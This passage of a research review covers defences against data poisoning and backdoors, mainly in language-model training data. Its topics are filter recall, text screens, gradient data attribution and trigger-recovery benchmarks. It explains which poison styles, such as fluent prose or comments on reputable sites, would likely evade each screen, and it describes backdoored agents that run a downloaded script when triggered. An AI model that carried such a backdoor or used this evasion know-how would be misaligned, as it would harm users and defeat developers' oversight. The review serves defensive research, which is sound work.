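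Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so some defences try to repair the existing one. ABL needs only some of the poisoned examples, since unlearning them can break the link between trigger and target. Other methods fine-tune the model on a small set of clean images without identifying any poisoned examples. In BackdoorBench, this often worked better at a poison rate of 10% than at 5%. For one attack, the model trained with 5% poison already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it very little.

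A developer can also try to keep the backdoor out of the model during training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a temporary branch that learns easy patterns, including triggers, while the main network learns the rest. The method remained effective with up to half the data poisoned, though accuracy on clean images fell for two attacks at poisoning rates above 30% and 40%. The poisoned examples stay in the dataset, so an ordinary model later trained on it could still learn the backdoor.

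A model with a low attack success rate can still misclassify triggered images. For example, it may no longer label a marked car a "cat" but still call it a truck. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how often defended models gave triggered images their true class. The models did so less often on datasets with more classes.

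## Can cleaning methods find poison in language-model training data?

Suppose a crawl contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of the poison while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean documents. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. Reading them all at a minute each would take about eight years of full-time work. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in every 400,000 clean documents.

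Poisoning also affects the document collections that some chatbots search while answering, according to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which proposes a way to detect it.

Instead of reading everything the detector flags, a developer could delete it all. That would remove 1% of the text, which is little compared with what developers already discard. Olmo 3's final mix, for example, had about a third as many web documents as the pool it came from. Deletion would do more harm if the false alarms were mostly in one kind of text, such as programming forums.

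The developer still couldn't tell whether anyone had attacked the crawl. Even if the false alarms were independent, their number would typically vary by about 1,000 from one crawl to the next, which is enough to hide 248 extra flags.

### How much poison does a filter have to catch?

Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in command-line agents, argue that filters must catch nearly all the poison because so little of it is enough. They added their own poison to FineWeb, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered, so it did not have to pass a filter before training.

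Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the share of poisoned documents a filter must remove depends on how many the attacker plants. Their gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. A filter that removed 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, which should stop the attack. If the attacker planted ten times as many, the same filter would leave 1,000, more than the 250 that worked.

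| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

A developer doesn't know which row applies, so they can't treat any recall below 100% as safe. But if a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker still has to plant ten times as much for the same effect. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would need about 1.9 million randomly chosen pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 comments past an additional filter with 90% recall.

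Hu's results also show that removing most of the poison can help. At a tenth of the original dose, the rare-string backdoor's success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8%, though with only one training run at each dose. A filter that removed 90% of the poison might therefore have nearly stopped that attack.

These calculations assume that a filter is equally likely to catch any poisoned document, but a real filter may catch every document in one style and none in another. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run published filtering tools on their own text before planting it, which would let them choose a style that passes. Developers who release their data and tools make such testing easier.

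### What text screens can catch

Developers can filter text before training without knowing what an attacker wants. Their existing filters are meant to remove low-quality text, but some would also remove poison.

Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, should expose a document that is half gibberish, but it can miss a few words of gibberish in a long page. As an invented example, suppose ordinary text has an average loss of 3 per token, which is a perplexity of e³, or about 20, and gibberish has a loss of 10. A document that is half gibberish then has an average loss of 6.5 and a perplexity of 665, but 50 tokens of gibberish in a page of 2,000 tokens raise the page's perplexity only from 20 to 24. A developer could find those 50 tokens by scoring short passages separately, but product codes, tables and program output would also score highly. Graf's filtering experiment did not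 include a perplexity screen.

Repetition rules measure how much of a document is repeated lines or phrases. They might catch poison that teaches a model to repeat its prompt, because each example contains the same passage twice. Like perplexity filters, they may miss a short repeated passage in a long page.

A quality classifier rejected all the jumbled texts that Bouaziz and colleagues used for indirect poisoning. But such classifiers can let through false claims written fluently, as well as comments on well-written pages.

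Deduplication would stop an attacker from planting the same document 250 times. It does less against a comment pasted under 250 different articles, since the full pages differ. Graf and colleagues' filter for duplicate documents had no effect on how many planted comments survived. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their poisoned documents, with 500,000 possible combinations, so the documents would be hard to find by looking for near-duplicates.

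However, Hu's documents all had to teach the same command, which downloads a script from one fixed address. A developer could look for unfamiliar addresses that appear in many unrelated documents. This would be easier with Hu's 500,000 documents than with 250, but it would also flag the installation commands of newly popular software. The prose of each document leaves little signal for filters that look for known patterns or anomalies, as Hu and colleagues say, but this is less clearly true of the whole set.

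Provenance screening filters documents by source rather than wording. Hu and colleagues suggest that a developer could favor trusted publishers and give less weight to anonymous text. This is one of the few screens that could affect well-written poison, but it would also remove honest writing by unknown people. Trusted sources can also contain poison, for instance if someone inserts it into Wikipedia just before a snapshot.

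The table lists the screens that look most promising for each style. Except for the jumbled-text result, these are judgements based on how the screens work, not measured detection rates.

| Style of poison | Most promising screen | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Perplexity of short passages | A short run of gibberish in a long page, if the screen scores only whole pages |
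| A prompt followed by its exact repetition | Repetition rules | A short repetition in a long page |
| Jumbled text for indirect poisoning | Quality classifier | More fluent text with the same effect, if someone can produce it |
| Conversations with speaker labels | Search for the labels | The same conversation without labels |
| A false rule stated in ordinary prose | Provenance, or a search for repeated addresses | Varied documents from sources the developer trusts |
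| Slanted opinions | Provenance | Comments on reputable sites |

The last two styles read as ordinary prose, and an attacker may lose little by using them. In Graf's experiment, removing the speaker labels from planted comments made almost no difference before post-training. At a poison rate of 0.1%, comments without labels shifted the models' preferences by 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 19 to 21 for comments with labels. After post-training, both kinds had little effect on the two largest models.

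In Hu's experiment, poison written as ordinary prose was both harder to filter and more effective than poison written as example conversations. The two experiments taught models different behaviours, so they don't show whether making poison harder to filter usually makes it less effective.

### Tracing an output to its sources

Data attribution starts from an output the model has already produced. If a coding agent issues a strange command, its developer could look for the training documents that made that command more likely, delete them and retrain the model.

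The gradient-based influence estimates used for data valuation can in principle answer this question, but storing the gradients takes too much space. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters would take up 140 terabytes. At that rate, 100 million documents would need 1.4 million terabytes.

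Several methods compress the gradients. RapidIn uses random projections, which combine many numbers into fewer while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. TrackStar, designed for pretraining data, also uses projections, and it corrects for the size of the gradients and for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In-Run Data Shapley instead adds up each example's estimated effect on a validation loss while the model trains. The developer must choose the validation examples before training, so the scores cannot explain a backdoor that someone discovers later.

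Ran and colleagues' own method, RISE, uses only the model's last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. For each position in a text, RISE uses two lists of numbers, the input to the last layer (h) and the prediction error (r). The prediction error is the probability the model gave each token, with 1 subtracted for the token that came next. If a model with a three-word vocabulary gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, "dog" 0.7 and "sun" 0.1, and the next word is "cat", then r is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1).

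The last layer's gradient at that position is the product of these two lists, so the similarity between positions in two texts is

(r · r′) × (h · h′)

The similarity is high when the model makes similar errors in similar contexts. RISE combines the errors and contexts from all the positions in a text and compresses the result. A second version also counts errors on words with related meanings as similar. In a small demonstration with a sentence about a sleeping cat, this version moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth and an advertisement for cat food from fifth to sixth.

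RISE gets r and h by running each text through the model once, without calculating gradients for the other layers. For 5,000 examples and a model with 1 billion parameters, its index takes up 61 megabytes, while RapidIn's takes up 1.6 gigabytes. With a 32-billion-parameter model, RISE took between four and five minutes to index 5,000 examples. At that speed, indexing 100 million similar texts would take about 1,400 hours on the same hardware, which is feasible for a large developer. Web pages are often longer than the test examples, so indexing them would take more time.

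### Finding 438 poisoned examples among 5,000

Ran and colleagues tested attribution methods on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, 438 of which contained a backdoor trigger. They gave each method 100 outputs that also contained the trigger and had it rank the 5,000 examples by their influence on each output. They repeated the test with models that had not been fine-tuned on the examples.

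The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Pythia-6.9B. Each range covers results for four cut-offs, from the top 5 examples to the top 100.

| Method | After fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.998–1.000 | 0.992–0.998 |
| RapidIn | 0.80–0.89 | 0.05–0.17 |
| TrackStar | 0.68–0.90 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.30–0.41 | Same |
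| BM25 keyword search | 0.26–0.28 | Same |

RISE's almost perfect scores show that the examples it ranks highest are nearly all poisoned, but not how many of the 438 poisoned examples a developer could remove without also deleting many clean ones. The researchers scored only the two ends of each ranking, so a cut-off of 100 covers the 100 highest-ranked examples and the 100 lowest. The top 100 can contain at most 23% of the poisoned examples.

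More surprisingly, the last column shows that RISE ranked the poisoned examples at the top even before fine-tuning, when the 5,000 examples had not yet influenced the model. It must have been detecting examples that resembled the outputs, not tracing what had caused them. As Ran and colleagues point out, this is useful to a developer who knows what bad behaviour looks like and wants to screen new data for it. But because of this, a high score in this test is weak evidence that a method can identify which training examples caused an output.

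A more direct test of causation used a different pool of 2,000 examples. It involved fine-tuning models 384 times on random halves of the pool and checking how well each method's scores predicted the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, RISE got 0.204, TrackStar got 0.178 and random scores got 0.011. RISE's predictions were clearly better than chance but still poor.

Data Shapley did worse than RISE at finding the 438 examples and took much longer. On a model with 1 billion parameters, two versions of it scored 0.49 and 0.63 for the top 50 examples, compared with 0.98 for RISE, and took roughly 60 and 230 times as much GPU time. Each version used only 32 random orders of the examples, so more orders might have improved the scores but would have taken even more GPU time.

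### Why a crawl is much harder

The 438 examples are 8.8% of the pool. In the crawl of 100 million documents, the 250 poisoned ones are 0.00025%, a share about 35,000 times smaller. Ran and colleagues measured part of this difference by adding web pages to the pool:

| Pool | Share containing the trigger | RISE, top 10 | Keyword search, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.8% | 0.940 | 0.279 |
| 105,000 | 0.42% | 0.383 | 0.188 |
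| 1,005,000 | 0.046% | 0.141 | 0.075 |

In the largest pool, an average of 5.9% of RISE's ten highest-ranked documents contained the trigger. That is more than 100 times better than chance, but most of the documents a person checked would still be clean. Among the top 100 documents, keyword search found a higher share with the trigger than RISE did, 5.2% against 3.4%. This test used RISE's smallest index, and a larger one might do better. But even the largest pool had a poisoned share about 180 times higher than the crawl would have.

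The test also gives the defender outputs that contain the trigger. A defender who noticed the string these outputs share could search the training data for it and find all 438 examples in seconds. The researchers used the same kind of search to decide which documents in the larger pools counted as poisoned. In the largest pool, 26 of those documents came from the added web pages and were not planted for the test.

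Attribution might help more when there is no distinctive string to search for, as with false claims. Ran and colleagues tested this by using attribution methods to find the documents behind a model's factual answers. As the pool grew from 20,000 documents to a million, the share of relevant documents that RISE ranked in its top ten fell from 52% to 32%. For TrackStar, it fell from 44% to 2%.

The 5,000-example test resembles real fine-tuning data more closely. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. If a contractor supplied 10,000 examples, 90 of them poisoned, the detector from the start of this section would flag about 89 poisoned examples and 99 clean ones. One person could read all of these in a day.

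### Toxic examples and safe look-alikes

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods with simpler ways of finding toxic or biased training examples. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and gave the attribution methods a separate set of unsafe examples to compare against. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe replies to toxic requests, such as refusals.

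The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve across their datasets. The first three methods used Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three are existing safety classifiers, which are trained to recognise harmful text.

| Method | What it uses | Standard version | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | The model's internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
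| LESS | Directions of gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | Directions of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Safety classifier | 0.269 | 0.253 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues treat as a simple baseline, beat every attribution method except DataInf and EKFAC, which could not run on that model. On the smaller Pythia-1B, LESS scored slightly higher than representation similarity in the standard version (0.704 against 0.672).

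Adding safe look-alikes hurt the attribution methods and representation similarity much more than the best safety classifiers. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods flagged many of the refusals, because a refusal shares its subject and style with a harmful answer to the same request. Someone using attribution to look for poison could make a similar mistake. For example, an article that debunks a planted claim might rank close to the claim.

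The safety classifiers did well because they had already been trained to recognize toxic text. They would be unlikely to flag a comment that prefers one aircraft maker to another, or a technical note that recommends the wrong command, so their success here doesn't show that they could find such poison.

*DATE-LM* also includes a test that more closely resembles finding planted false claims. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training documents, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, so that methods could not find the source of a claim by matching words alone. On Pythia-1B, the attribution method LESS ranked 50% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for keyword search. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best attribution method and representation similarity both found about 63%. Attribution can therefore improve on simpler methods when matching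 words is unreliable, but representation similarity sometimes works just as well.

### Looking for poison without knowing the trigger

All of these attribution tests give the method an example of the bad behaviour. No one appears to have published a method in 2026 that reliably finds poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus unless the trigger or the behaviour is already known, although work this recent is easy to miss.

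*ToxScreen* (2026) instead examines the finished model. It is a benchmark for auditors who cannot access the training data, for example because they are checking an open model or the attacker has deleted the poison. It tests whether methods can recover unknown triggers from deliberately poisoned models. Ranking candidate strings by how often they set off the attack found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three more-complex methods, which use gradients to build a prompt that produces the bad behaviour, never found it. They produced other strings that could make the model misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor.

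The successful search still needs a way to recognise the attack and a list of candidates that includes the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an auditor could test each token individually, but there are 10 billion possible pairs. If the search finds the trigger, a developer who still has the training data can look for it there. This avoids the base-rate problem as long as the trigger is rare in ordinary text. Searching the data would help less with Hu's more dangerous trigger, which also appears in normal use. *ToxScreen* also includes models that write negatively about a chosen subject whenever it comes up. A search for that subject's name would return ordinary pages along with the planted ones.

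Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is. A developer could limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, or require a person to approve risky commands. If one of these controls catches a harmful command, the developer can also try to trace that output back to the training data.
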